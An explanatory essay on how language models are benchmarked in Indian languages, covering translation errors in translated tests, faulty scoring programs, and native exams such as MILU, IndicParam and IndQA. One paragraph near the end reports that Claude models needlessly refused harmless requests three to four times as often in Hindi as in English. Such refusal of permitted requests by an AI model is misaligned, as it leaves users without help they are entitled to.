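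The generative models did worse on the Indian languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 49.1 percent on XNLI in Urdu, compared with 76.2 in English, and translating the Urdu into English first raised its score only to 54. In Doddapaneni and colleagues' tests, fine-tuned MuRIL scored 67.6 on the Urdu version of the task. Another GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, averaged 49.6 percent on IndicXNLI with its instructions in English. When Ahuja and colleagues translated the instructions into the test language, its average fell to 38.7, only about five points above guessing. A badly chosen prompt can evidently bring a generative model's score close to guessing, much as an untrained classifier does with an encoder's.

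The comparison was uneven because the encoders had trained on many English examples of the task, while OpenAI's models saw only a few. But OpenAI's models may have seen the test questions in training. Ahuja and colleagues suspected this of GPT-4 because it could correctly describe the XNLI and IndicXNLI datasets from memory. If so, the scores understate the encoders' lead.

The other comparison used multiple-choice questions, so it is more relevant to IndicMMLU-Pro. For *The Belebele Benchmark*, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) wrote 900 four-option questions about short passages and had professional translators produce versions in 122 language variants. They added a classifier to the larger XLM-RoBERTa and fine-tuned the model on about 67,500 English examples. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo instructions in English and no examples.

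XLM-RoBERTa, a model with 550 million parameters, averaged 54.0 percent across all the languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, averaged 51.1 percent, and random guessing would average 25 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo was far ahead in English, at 87.7 percent against 76.2. But XLM-RoBERTa was more useful across a wider range of languages, scoring at least 50 percent in 65 percent of the language variants, compared with 44 percent of them for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

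Fine-tuned on English examples alone, XLM-RoBERTa scored 59.6 percent in Bengali and 49.3 in Assamese on Belebele. When Bandarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned it on machine translations of the examples, those scores rose to 63.7 and 56.9. With English examples alone, its corrected score in Bengali is 0.46, compared with 0.02 on IndicMMLU-Pro. The model in Belebele may have been a larger version, and reading questions are easier than exam questions, but XLM-RoBERTa can clearly answer multiple-choice questions in Bengali once trained to do so.

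The encoders' lead in these 2023 comparisons doesn't show which type of model serves Indian languages better today. OpenAI released GPT-4o the following year, and frontier models have improved greatly since.

Even with fine-tuning, the older encoders might not have scored well on IndicMMLU-Pro. Belebele gives the model a passage that contains the answer, while MMLU-Pro requires university-level knowledge and several steps of reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma-2B, a generative model with roughly ten times as many parameters as MuRIL, scored only 15.9 percent on the English MMLU-Pro, even when it could write out its reasoning. A well-trained MuRIL would probably do no better on the Hindi version.

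A fair test would be easy to run because *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* already describes a split of the English ten-option questions, with 8,004 for training and 1,413 for testing. The paper also reports that generative models generally did best when the training and test questions had the same number of options, so fine-tuning on four-option exams might not be enough. On 1,413 questions, a guesser would score 10 percent, give or take 1.6 points, so the test could detect even a result as modest as Gemma's.

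## What translation does to a test

GPT-4o scored far enough above chance on IndicMMLU-Pro that guessing alone can't explain its results. But a program translated every question, and a model can lose points on a translated test for several reasons. If a model misses a question about American contract law in Kannada, it may be weak in Kannada, or the translation may be so bad that a Kannada-speaking lawyer couldn't answer the question either. The subject may also be the problem, since American contract law is foreign to most Kannada speakers and the model's training data will include little Kannada text about it.

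Poor understanding of Kannada is a weakness in the model, while a question damaged in translation is a fault in the test. Foreign content is harder to classify, because a model that learned American law from English text may answer questions about it well in Kannada yet know little about the law that applies in Karnataka.

### How KJ and colleagues translated and checked the questions

KJ and colleagues translated the questions and answer options with IndicTrans2, an open translation model with about a billion parameters, using the same settings for all nine languages. They then checked the results in three ways.

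As one check, they used back-translation, running part of the translated text back into English, again with IndicTrans2, and comparing it with the original. Their main measure was chrF++, which scores how much two texts overlap in short runs of letters and words, from 0 to 100. The pass mark was 50, and Hindi averaged 78.1, Gujarati 77.7 and Tamil 74.3. For the other six languages they give only a preliminary range of 73 to 79. They also measured how many edits would turn the returned text into the original, which came to about 42 per 100 words for Hindi and 46 for Tamil.

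They also used LaBSE, a model that converts sentences in many languages into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. A similarity of 1 means that two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The average similarity between the English questions and their translations was 0.911 to 0.919, depending on the language, and for the answer options it was 0.924 to 0.932. KJ and colleagues offer nothing to compare these figures with, such as the similarity between a question and a deliberately spoiled translation of it, so it is hard to tell whether they are as high as they look. Back-translation, the other automatic check, ranks Hindi first, Gujarati second and Tamil third, but the similarity scores for questions put these three languages in the opposite order.

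For the last check, thirteen native speakers rated 9,000 pairs of English and translated sentences, 1,000 in each language, from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency and style. These ratings would be the best evidence of the test's quality, but KJ and colleagues do not report them. They say the proofreaders improved the dataset but do not explain what the proofreaders changed. Five languages, including Hindi and Tamil, had only one proofreader each. The other four had two, who shared the workload, so the ratings would probably not show how far two readers agree.

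### What back-translation can and cannot detect

KJ and colleagues print several sample questions with their translations and back-translations. Four phrases from these samples show what the method can do.

| Language | English original | Literal meaning of the translation | After back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | embryological origin | thematic origin, or thematic appearance | thematic appearance |
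| Gujarati | pupil of your eye | petal of your eye | your eyelid |
| Hindi | eye-piece lens | eyepiece lens | I-piece lens |
| Gujarati | eye-piece lens | lens of the piece of the eye | lens of the eyepiece |

The Tamil phrase comes from a question about the hyoid, a small bone in the neck. The English question asks which part of the embryo the bone develops from. The Tamil translation renders "embryological" with a word built on *karu*, which can mean an embryo, but the whole word normally means a theme or subject, so the reference to the embryo was lost. The next Tamil word was acceptable because it can mean "origin", but it can also mean "appearance", and the translation back into English wrongly used that sense.

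Anyone who reads "the thematic appearance of the hyoid bone" can tell that something has gone wrong, but the question still scores above the pass mark. Seven of its nine words come back unchanged, and its chrF++ score is about 57 by the standard formula. KJ and colleagues even use this example to argue that "the core meaning is preserved" in their lowest-scoring language.

A good translation can score much lower. One Hindi question begins with "Say the pupil of your eye has a diameter of 5 mm" in the original and "Suppose your pupil is 5 mm in diameter" after back-translation. The Hindi is correct, but this clause scores only about 32 because chrF++ measures how closely the wording matches. A higher pass mark would catch more errors but also reject many sound translations. For part of a Hindi test suite, *Benchmarking Hindi LLMs* (2025) accepted a machine translation only if its back-translation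 scored at least 90, and otherwise used a language model's translation.

Back-translation gives the wrong result for both versions of "eye-piece". The Hindi translation spells the English word in Hindi letters, which is normal usage, but IndicTrans2 misread the sound "eye" as "I" when translating it back. The error is in the check, and the test question is fine. The Gujarati translation is a word-for-word rendering that means a fragment of an eye, but translating it word for word back into English produces flawless English, which hides the mistake. Back-translation cannot reveal an error that the program undoes on the way back, and such errors are more likely when the same program translates in both directions.

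Some translation errors also have no effect on a model's score. The pupil question is how much more light a telescope 50 cm wide can gather than an eye with a 5 mm opening. The amount of light grows with the square of the width, so the answer is (500/5)², or 10,000 times. A model can work this out from the numbers even if the Gujarati text has "petal" instead of "pupil". The hyoid question depends on the one word that the translation lost, though a strong model might recover the meaning if the answer options name parts of an embryo. The number of translation errors is therefore a poor guide to the number of points lost.

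### Errors in newer translations

Newer language models translate more fluently, but a fluent translation can still change what a question tests. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a large suite of tests for Indian languages. Before building it, researchers from NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, the Indian research group behind IndicBERT, had frontier models translate two English tests with a simple prompt. They then looked for questions that no longer tested the same thing.

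Translating a school science question could weaken or drop the word "except", which reverses the correct answer. It could also give answer options such as "increase" and "decrease" similar or identical wording, or turn "theory" and "hypothesis" into the same everyday word. One genetics question asked students to choose between R, rr, Rr and RR. Indian scripts have no capital letters, so writing these symbols in an Indian script makes different answers look the same.

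In programming exercises, the translation could confuse technical terms such as "substring" and "subsequence", or change code that should have stayed in English. The frontier models also sometimes corrected mistakes in the original exercise. This may improve the exercise, but the English and translated versions no longer match, so a difference in scores between them is harder to interpret.

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat then designed a more careful process. They wrote separate instructions for each test and translated each question together with all its options. A language model graded every translation out of 100, and anything below 98 went back for correction. About 90 percent passed the first time, and nearly half of the rest passed after correction. The number of translations with major or critical errors fell from 1,721 to 170.

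Native speakers reviewed every translation that still failed the automatic grader and a random 20 percent of those that had passed. They judged only 73.1 percent of the sampled passing translations valid. Common problems included technical terms left in English, mistranslations, and missing or repeated text. The final suite includes the reviewers' corrections, but most of the translations that passed had no human review. If the random sample was representative, about a quarter of those also have faults.

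Of the translations they checked, reviewers judged 95.9 percent valid in Nepali, 49.2 percent in Urdu and 46.6 percent in Tamil. Reviewers in different languages may have understood "valid" differently, which could explain part of this spread. The Nepali reviewers edited 60 percent of the translations even though they considered nearly all of them valid.

Tamil was also GPT-4o's weakest language on IndicMMLU-Pro, and it had the lowest back-translation score of the three languages with published scores. This fits the idea that bad translation lowered GPT-4o's Tamil score. But Urdu did almost as badly as Tamil in the human review, and it was one of GPT-4o's best languages. The two projects used different translation systems, so the review can't be used to estimate how many of the Tamil or Urdu questions in IndicMMLU-Pro are faulty.

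Questions written in the test language can still be flawed. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat audited MILU, the test built from Indian examinations, they removed more than 3,500 questions, most of them because part of the question was missing. Three models scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the cleaned version.

### Repairing a mathematics test

MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) provides the clearest evidence that a faulty test can create a language gap. It consists of 250 English word problems with numerical answers, which professional translators put into ten other languages, including Bengali and Telugu. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) gave the test to 11 models and found that all of them did better in English than in any other language.

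They then looked at questions that most of the strong models got wrong in a particular language. Some had clear translation errors. For example, the German version of a question about how many girls were *not* in the girl scouts was missing the "not". They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate the suspect questions again, checked whether the models could now solve them, and if not, repeated the process or reworded the question. They also clarified 22 of the English questions, including one whose official answer did not follow from its wording.

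The program that read the models' answers was faulty too. It did not convert Bengali numerals, so it marked correct answers written in them as wrong. It also misread French numbers, in which a dot can separate thousands. Peter and colleagues rewrote the program and tested the models again. The table gives, in points, each model's English score minus its Bengali or Telugu score, before and after the repairs.

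| Model | Bengali, before | Bengali, after | Telugu, before | Telugu, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.8 | 4.4 | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.2 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 20.4 | 11.6 | 11.2 | 6.8 |

Gemma 3 27B's gap in Bengali came mostly from the scoring program. With the original questions, the new program raised its score from 45.2 to 86.4 percent. In Telugu, the new program did not raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, but the corrected questions alone raised it from 92.8 to 99.2 percent. In Bengali, neither fix alone raised Gemini's score by more than 1.2 points, but together they raised it by 8.4.

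Scoring programs can go wrong in the same way on other Indian-language tests. In IndicIFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat found a letter-counting program that silently replaced Indian letters with random Latin ones. IndicMMLU-Pro avoids the problem of number formats because models choose from up to ten options. But KJ and colleagues do not explain how they scored GPT-4o, so readers cannot rule out a similar fault.

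The repaired MGSM probably makes the language gap look a little too small. Peter and colleagues kept revising questions until strong models could solve them, so a sound Telugu translation that the models failed on would also have been revised, and may have become easier. The strongest models also score close to 100 percent in every language, which leaves almost no room for a gap, and the researchers note that harder tests might still show one. The smaller models, which had more room to differ, kept gaps of 4 to 12 points in Bengali and Telugu after the repairs. Still, the study shows that a 5-point gap between English and Telugu can come almost entirely from the test.

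### The cost of a translation error

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, May 2026) estimated by how many points translation errors lower test scores. The study analysed MMLU and two other tests that the commercial translation service DeepL had translated from English into official languages of the European Union. Four language models marked the errors in a sample of 651 translated questions, and eight other models answered the questions.

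A simple comparison of faulty and sound translations would be misleading, because harder questions may also be harder to translate. The researchers therefore estimated the probability of a correct answer with this formula:

Pr(correct) = σ(b₁T + b₂S + b₃E + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains at least one error, and S is 1 if the English original has a fault. E is 1 if the same model answered the English version correctly. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model, and the function σ turns the total into a probability. The number b₁ measures how a translation error changes the odds of a correct answer, with everything else held equal.

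On average, the tested models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly when its translation had an error, depending on which model had marked the errors. For questions that the tested model got right in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. The drop over a whole test is smaller because some translations have no errors. GPT-5.2, whose error marks agreed best with those of professional linguists, found at least one error in 63 percent of the translations. Based on its marks, the estimated drop was 6.8 points per faulty question, or about 4.3 points (0.63 × 6.8) over the whole test.

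Thellmann and colleagues also predicted what each model would have scored without translation errors. The predicted scores were roughly 1 to 4.6 points higher than the actual ones, but the models' ranking was almost the same. This is limited evidence that translation errors don't affect the ranking, because the formula uses one b₁ for all eight models. It therefore assumes that an error shifts every model's odds equally, which made a large change in the order unlikely.

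These figures also may not apply to Indian languages, because all the languages in the study are European and all the translations came from DeepL. IndicTrans2 may make more errors than DeepL, or more serious ones. It is also uncertain how accurately the study identified errors, since GPT-5.2's marks matched the linguists' only moderately well (0.55, where 1 is full agreement). The result is best read as a rough estimate that ordinary translation errors lower the score on a whole test by a few points.

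A direct estimate of how much translation affects Hindi scores would need one model, one prompt and two translations of the same questions. Comparing GPT-4o's Hindi scores on IndicMMLU-Pro and MMLU-ProX comes close, but the prompts probably differed, which could explain the whole 17.5-point difference. The NVIDIA and AI4Bharat suite includes another translation of MMLU-Pro, so researchers could now run the comparison properly.

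### When the content is foreign

Even a perfect translation of MMLU-Pro would still test what the English test's makers chose to ask. For Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the older MMLU, annotators labelled questions by whether answering them required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, October 2026) reports that 27.8 percent of the labelled questions were culturally specific in this sense. The ranking of models can also change when only those questions are counted.

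IndicMMLU-Pro does not label its questions this way. Its share may well be different, because MMLU-Pro puts more weight on reasoning, and a physics problem usually works as well in Marathi as in English.

Foreign content may also lower a model's score, which could be mistaken for poor language ability. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat cite research in which models did better when a question's language matched its cultural setting. If this holds for Indian languages, a model could do poorly on an American question in Hindi but well on a comparable Indian one. A model that knows a lot about America can also score well in Hindi on a test with almost no questions about India.

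*Gold vs. Translation* tested whether a translated test can replace one written in the language. The researchers gave 29 models DeepL translations of MMLU in five Nordic and Baltic languages, along with tests originally written in those languages. They first compared the model rankings from the two kinds of test, using a measure that is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

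Strong models tend to do well on almost any test, so similar rankings are not enough. The researchers predicted each model's score on the native test from its size and its reading ability in the language, measured by Belebele. Then they added its translated MMLU score to see whether the prediction improved. The fourth column of the table shows how much more of the variation between models the added score explained, in percentage points.

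| Native test | Language | Agreement of rankings | Added explanation | Evidence that MMLU helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University entrance and professional exams | Swedish | 0.89 | 12.8 | Robust |
| Exam questions from the INCLUDE collection | Lithuanian | 0.87 | 7.6 | Robust |
| Public broadcaster's quiz | Norwegian | 0.85 | 4.1 | Robust |
| School exams | Estonian | 0.88 | 2.4 | Robust |
| Exam questions from the INCLUDE collection | Estonian | 0.72 | 5.9 | Marginal |
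| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 0.82 | 0.9 | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | Swedish | 0.51 | 3.5 | None |

An agreement of 0.89 means that the two tests put about 94 of every 100 pairs of models in the same order. For facts about Sweden, the figure is only about 76, compared with 50 by chance. The translated MMLU score also did not help predict which models knew those facts to a statistically significant degree. Rankings can agree closely even when the MMLU score adds little information. For Danish citizenship, agreement was 0.82, but size and reading ability already explained nearly everything that the MMLU score could.

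The poor result on Swedish facts could be due to the test's format as well as its local content. It was the only test in which models had to write their own answers, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. The translated MMLU did help to predict results on the Norwegian quiz, even though many of the quiz's questions are about Norwegian culture, geography and current affairs.

The exact figures apply only to these five languages, DeepL's translations and these 29 models. But in any language, translating a test cannot add subjects that the original leaves out. A Tamil version of MMLU-Pro may be a reasonable guide to how models would rank on an Indian engineering exam, but it is probably a much worse guide to what they know about Tamil literature or the local government of Tamil Nadu.

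### Which gaps translation errors can distort

Translation errors could explain some of GPT-4o's 6.3-point gap between Hindi and Tamil, because each language has its own translation. How much depends on how serious the errors are. If an error lowers the chance of a correct answer by 6 to 8 points, as in the European results, errors would have to be at least 79 percentage points more common in Tamil than in Hindi to produce the whole gap, which is hard to believe. But an error that makes a question unanswerable would reduce GPT-4o's chance of a correct answer from about 45 percent, its Hindi average, to about 11 percent. Such errors would explain the entire gap if they were 19 percentage points more common in Tamil. The missing proofreading scores might have shown whether this is plausible.

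Translation errors make the gap between English and the Indian languages look larger than it is, because only the translated versions contain them. If these errors lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.3 points, as in the European estimate, the smaller estimate of its gap would fall from 11.6 points to about 7. The larger estimate, 30.7 points, compares scores obtained with different ways of prompting, a problem that correcting for translation errors can't fix.

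Translation errors probably reduced GPT-4o's 29-point lead over XLM-RoBERTa and its 26-point Hindi lead over Llama-3.1-8B. All the models answered the same translated questions, but a damaged question can make GPT-4o lose a point it would otherwise have earned, while it has almost no effect on the score of a model that is already guessing. Damaged questions also cannot explain GPT-4o mini's suspiciously high Tamil score, since they should have lowered it.

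## How newer models score across Indian languages

By late 2026, the strongest models answer translated MMLU questions almost as well in Hindi and Bengali as in English. Results are more mixed on exams written in India. Models score above 90 percent on one and mostly below 50 percent on another, even though both include Marathi, Gujarati and Odia.

### Hindi and Bengali on translated MMLU

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives results for its Claude models on Global-MMLU, which has MMLU questions in 42 languages. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score. The table shows the two Indian languages on the page, with Spanish and Yoruba for comparison.

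| Model | Hindi | Bengali | Spanish | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 98.1 | 87.0 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2, the strongest of the four models on this test, on November 9. The multilingual page doesn't list the English scores, but none can exceed 100 percent, so Fable 5.2 scores at most 0.6 points lower in Hindi than in English and at most 0.8 points lower in Bengali. For Haiku 5.5, the weakest model, the gaps are at most 3.4 and 4.6 points.

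These losses are small enough that the scoring rules matter. Anthropic left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that a model did not answer, up to 1.7 percent of the questions for a single score. If 1.7 percent were missing in Hindi and none in English, counting the missing answers as wrong would lower Fable 5.2's Hindi figure from 99.4 to 97.7 percent. The true effect is probably smaller, but it could easily be larger than the difference between Hindi and Spanish.

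A small loss in accuracy can also mean a noticeable rise in errors. If Fable 5.2 scored 95 percent in English, it would score 94.4 percent in Hindi. Its error rate would rise from 5.0 to 5.6 percent, which is about one extra mistake for every nine it makes in English.

Still, the gap has shrunk a great deal. In October 2025, Anthropic's *multilingual support* page listed five older Claude models. The best reached 96.7 percent of its English score in Hindi and 95.2 percent in Bengali, and the weakest reached 80.1 and 72.9 percent. That version of the page used a different translation of MMLU, made by professional translators for OpenAI, so better models may not account for the whole change. But the new translation is unlikely to explain most of it, at least for the weaker models.

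Other developers' models have small gaps too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the testing and safety document released with the model in February 2026, compares five models. The table shows how many points lower each model scored on average in the other languages than in English. MILU is the test built from Indian examinations.

| Model | Gap on Global-MMLU | Gap on MILU |
|---|---|---|
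| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 2.8 |

The Global-MMLU column is weak evidence about Indian languages, because the Claude models lost most of their points in African languages such as Igbo, Yoruba and Somali. The models also differed greatly in how much they reasoned before answering. On a sample of 100 English questions, Gemini 3 Pro typically used 1,078 thinking tokens per question and GPT-5.2 Pro used 127. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher on this test with thinking at its maximum setting than with thinking turned off. Gemini's longer reasoning may therefore partly explain its smaller gap, though the card does not report whether thinking helps more in other languages than in English.

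### A test that has stopped separating models

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The version that reasons before answering did only marginally better in Hindi and Bengali than OpenAI's earlier o3 model, according to *GPT-5*, an article in the trade magazine MultiLingual. The version without extended reasoning did slightly worse than o3 in all 13 languages tested. Three months later, in *Introducing IndQA* (2025), OpenAI called MMMLU, its translated version of MMLU, "saturated" because the top models all had similarly high scores.

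Anthropic's models have little room left to improve on Global-MMLU. Anthropic measured Claude Mythos 5 at 93.2 percent in June 2026. In September, it listed Claude Fable 5 at 93.6 and its successor, Fable 5.1, at 94.0. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, yet their scores differ by 0.4 points, as much as Fable 5.1 gained over Fable 5. All three scores came from single runs.

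A saturated test can still show that a model has reached a certain level. Fable 5.2 reads Hindi and Bengali well enough to answer nearly all the MMLU questions that it can answer in English. Thellmann and colleagues estimated that translation errors lowered other models' scores by several points in European languages, but Fable 5.2 scores less than one point lower in Hindi than in English. The Hindi translation may be cleaner, or the strongest models may be able to understand badly translated questions.

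A model can be weaker in Hindi than in English and still answer easy questions correctly in both. The weakness is more likely to cause errors on questions near the limit of the model's ability. The Global-MMLU results therefore don't show that Fable 5.2 would have a gap of under one point on MMLU-Pro or on university-level work in Hindi.

### Indian exam questions in ten languages

Anthropic's public table includes only two Indian languages, while MILU covers ten (Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu) and English. MILU has about 79,000 questions, many more than the other native benchmarks in this section.

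Anthropic reported an average of 93.0 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, compared with 92.1 for Claude Opus 5 and 89.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. These averages include English, but as one of eleven languages it has little effect on them. Even if Fable 5.1 had scored 100 percent in English, its average across the ten Indian languages would be 92.3, though its score in any one of them could be well below that.

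Fable 5.1 may be close to the highest score a model can realistically get on MILU. If NVIDIA and AI4Bharat audited all 79,000 questions, the faulty ones they removed made up about 4 percent of the test. A model would then have trouble scoring much above 96 percent on the uncleaned version unless it guessed well on the faulty questions, and Fable 5.1 is only a few points below that.

The gaps of 2 to 3 points that Anthropic found on MILU in February are harder to interpret than those on Global-MMLU. MILU uses different exam questions for each language, so the English set might be slightly easier. Comparing models is safer because all were tested on the same questions. Gemini 3 Pro's gap was 0.8 points smaller than Sonnet 4.5's, which a difference in exam difficulty cannot easily explain.

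Regional knowledge seems somewhat harder for these models than translated MMLU. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 scored 90.5 percent on INCLUDE, a collection of questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. The card has no separate score for any Indian language.

Exam scores can also miss differences that users would notice. In Anthropic's safety tests, Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.94 percent of harmless requests in Hindi and 0.21 percent in English, while Opus 4.6 refused 1.03 percent and 0.35 percent. Needless refusals were rare in both languages, but roughly three to four and a half times as common in Hindi.

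### IndicParam and the smaller languages

IndicParam, the test built from India's national exam for university teachers, covers languages that MILU leaves out, including Maithili, Santali, Bodo and Dogri. Maheshwari and colleagues took the questions from the 2012 to 2018 exam papers. They used software to extract the text, which native speakers then corrected. A check of a 5 percent sample found errors in 0.68 percent of the words.

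The researchers gave the test to 20 models in 2025. The table shows a selection, with accuracy in percent. Guessing would earn 25.

| Model | Average | Sanskrit | Odia | Marathi | Maithili | Santali | Bodo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 52.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5 | 45.0 | 54.8 | 48.7 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 40.4 | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.1 | 51.3 | 42.1 | 44.6 | 41.4 | 41.5 | 36.4 |
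| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.7 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 43.9 | 42.4 | 40.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.6 | 41.7 | 40.7 | 40.8 | 37.5 | 40.1 | 28.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37.3 | 38.6 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 34.4 | 36.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.8 | 33.8 | 34.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 33.8 | 25.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scores far higher than the other models in every language. After correcting for guessing, its average is 0.44, against 0.27 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Qwen3-4B, the best of the models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. GPT-5's corrected score in Bodo is 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5 is barely above chance in Bodo, though it does about as well in Maithili as in Marathi.

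The exams come from the language and literature papers, so a candidate in Maithili faces questions on Maithili grammar and writers. This helps explain the low scores, because many fluent speakers of a language could not answer graduate-level questions about its literary history.

Maheshwari and colleagues sorted the questions into language questions, which covered topics such as grammar and word meanings, and factual ones. Gemini averaged 69.8 percent on the language questions and 58 percent on the factual ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 49.8 and 43.5 percent. Missing knowledge may therefore be at least as much of a problem as poor command of the language, but the evidence is limited because the Gujarati set has only about six language questions and the Bodo set has none labelled as such.

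The testing conditions probably lowered some of the scores. The researchers limited the open-weight models to 50 tokens of output, too few to reason through a difficult question. They turned off thinking in one Qwen3 model and set it to low in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. They don't report the thinking settings for the proprietary models, so GPT-5 and Gemini may not have had the same chance to reason. Anthropic's 7-point gain from thinking on Global-MMLU suggests these settings could matter, though a gain of that size would not explain the whole 13-point difference between GPT-5 and Gemini.

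The paper also describes its scoring in two ways. In the description of the test setup, the models write out their answers, but the list of limitations refers to comparing the probabilities of the answer options. These methods can give different results, especially for small models that don't reliably follow instructions.

Three of the four proprietary models were small or fast versions: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok-4-Fast. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that even the strongest systems remain unreliable on these exams. Their results support this for the models they tested in 2025, but they did not test the larger Gemini or Claude models of the time. Newer models have since replaced all of these. IndicParam scores are best read as results for the weaker frontier models of 2025.

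### When scores in two languages can be compared

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 72.4 percent in Sanskrit and 55.7 percent in Marathi, even though Marathi has far more speakers and far more text on the web. Taken as a measure of language ability, these scores would mean that Gemini serves readers of Sanskrit much better than it serves most people in Maharashtra.

There is a simpler explanation, which is that the exams differ. A rough formula shows the problem. Treat a model's score in a language as its ability minus the difficulty of the exam:

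score = ability in the language − difficulty of the exam

On IndicParam, the Sanskrit score is 16.7 points higher than the Marathi score. The two languages have different questions, so the scores alone cannot show how much of that gap comes from ability and how much from question difficulty. Gaps on Global-MMLU are more informative about language because its questions are the same in each language, so their difficulty cancels out, apart from any translation errors.

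Comparing two models on the same exam also controls for its difficulty, since an easier exam would help both. Gemini beat GPT-5 by 17.6 points in Sanskrit and by 7.3 in Marathi, a difference of about 10 points. That figure is rough, because an easier exam can help a strong model more than a weak one, but it suggests that Gemini had some particular strength in the Sanskrit material.

Gemini scored 8.8 points higher in Odia than in Marathi, while GPT-5's scores in the two languages were almost equal and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse in Odia. An easier Odia exam therefore can't fully explain Gemini's higher score. Gemini may have learned more Odia, or its training data may have included some of the old exam papers, which are on a public website with their answer keys.

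Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that models do well in Sanskrit because language-technology researchers have studied it extensively. The subject of the exam could matter more, because scholars have written about Sanskrit grammar and literature in English and other languages for centuries, so a model could learn many of the answers without reading much Sanskrit. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the good Rajasthani results, including 66.6 percent for Gemini, to the language's closeness to Hindi.

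Gemini averaged higher in the languages that Maheshwari and colleagues call extremely low-resource (59.2 percent) than in the four better-resourced ones (54.9 percent), but only because of Sanskrit. The first average includes the Sanskrit exam and a separate set that mixes Sanskrit with English, on which Gemini scored 80.3 percent. Without those two sets, Gemini's average in the remaining six extremely low-resource languages is 53.9 percent, a point below its average in the better-resourced four. GPT-5 averaged 40.5 percent in the same six languages and 44.9 percent in the other four.

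That order is more plausible, but it measures the language gap no better, since the remaining exams still differ. Human candidates' scores would help, because if people found the Bodo paper much harder than the Marathi one, a model's lower score in Bodo would be less worrying.

### IndQA and questions chosen to be hard

OpenAI built IndQA to replace the kind of test that had become too easy for its models. A group of 261 Indian experts, including journalists, scholars and artists, wrote its 2,278 questions in ten Indian languages, English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English common in conversation. The questions cover subjects such as food, law, religion, literature and sport.

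A model writes its own answer to each question instead of choosing from several options. The expert who wrote the question also supplied a rubric, which lists what a good answer should include or avoid and assigns points to each item. Another AI model checks the answer against the rubric. For example, a question about a temple might have three criteria: naming the architectural style (5 points), explaining a feature of the tower (3) and giving the right century (2). An answer that gets the style and century right but leaves out the tower would score 7 out of 10.

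Rubrics give partial credit and make it almost impossible to score well by guessing. They also make the result depend on the grader. If the grading model reads Odia less well than Hindi, it may miss good points in an Odia answer, and the score would reflect the grader's ability as well as the tested model's.

To keep the questions difficult, OpenAI tested each one on its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only those that most of the models failed. This leaves room for future models to improve but makes the scores hard to compare.

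Keeping only the questions that one model fails can make that model look worse than an equally good one. Suppose models A and B each answer 70 of 100 questions acceptably, and the test's makers keep only the 30 that A failed. A now scores zero, but if B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B would answer about 21 of the 30. OpenAI's filter is milder because it uses a majority of several models, but the company warns that it could put all OpenAI models at a disadvantage against others.

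The same effect makes it harder to compare models over time. OpenAI reports that its models have improved significantly on IndQA but still have much room to improve. However, the filter removed many questions that GPT-4o and o3 could answer, so their scores are artificially low. OpenAI used GPT-5 in only some of the filtering, so part of GPT-5's lead over the older models may come from how OpenAI chose the questions.

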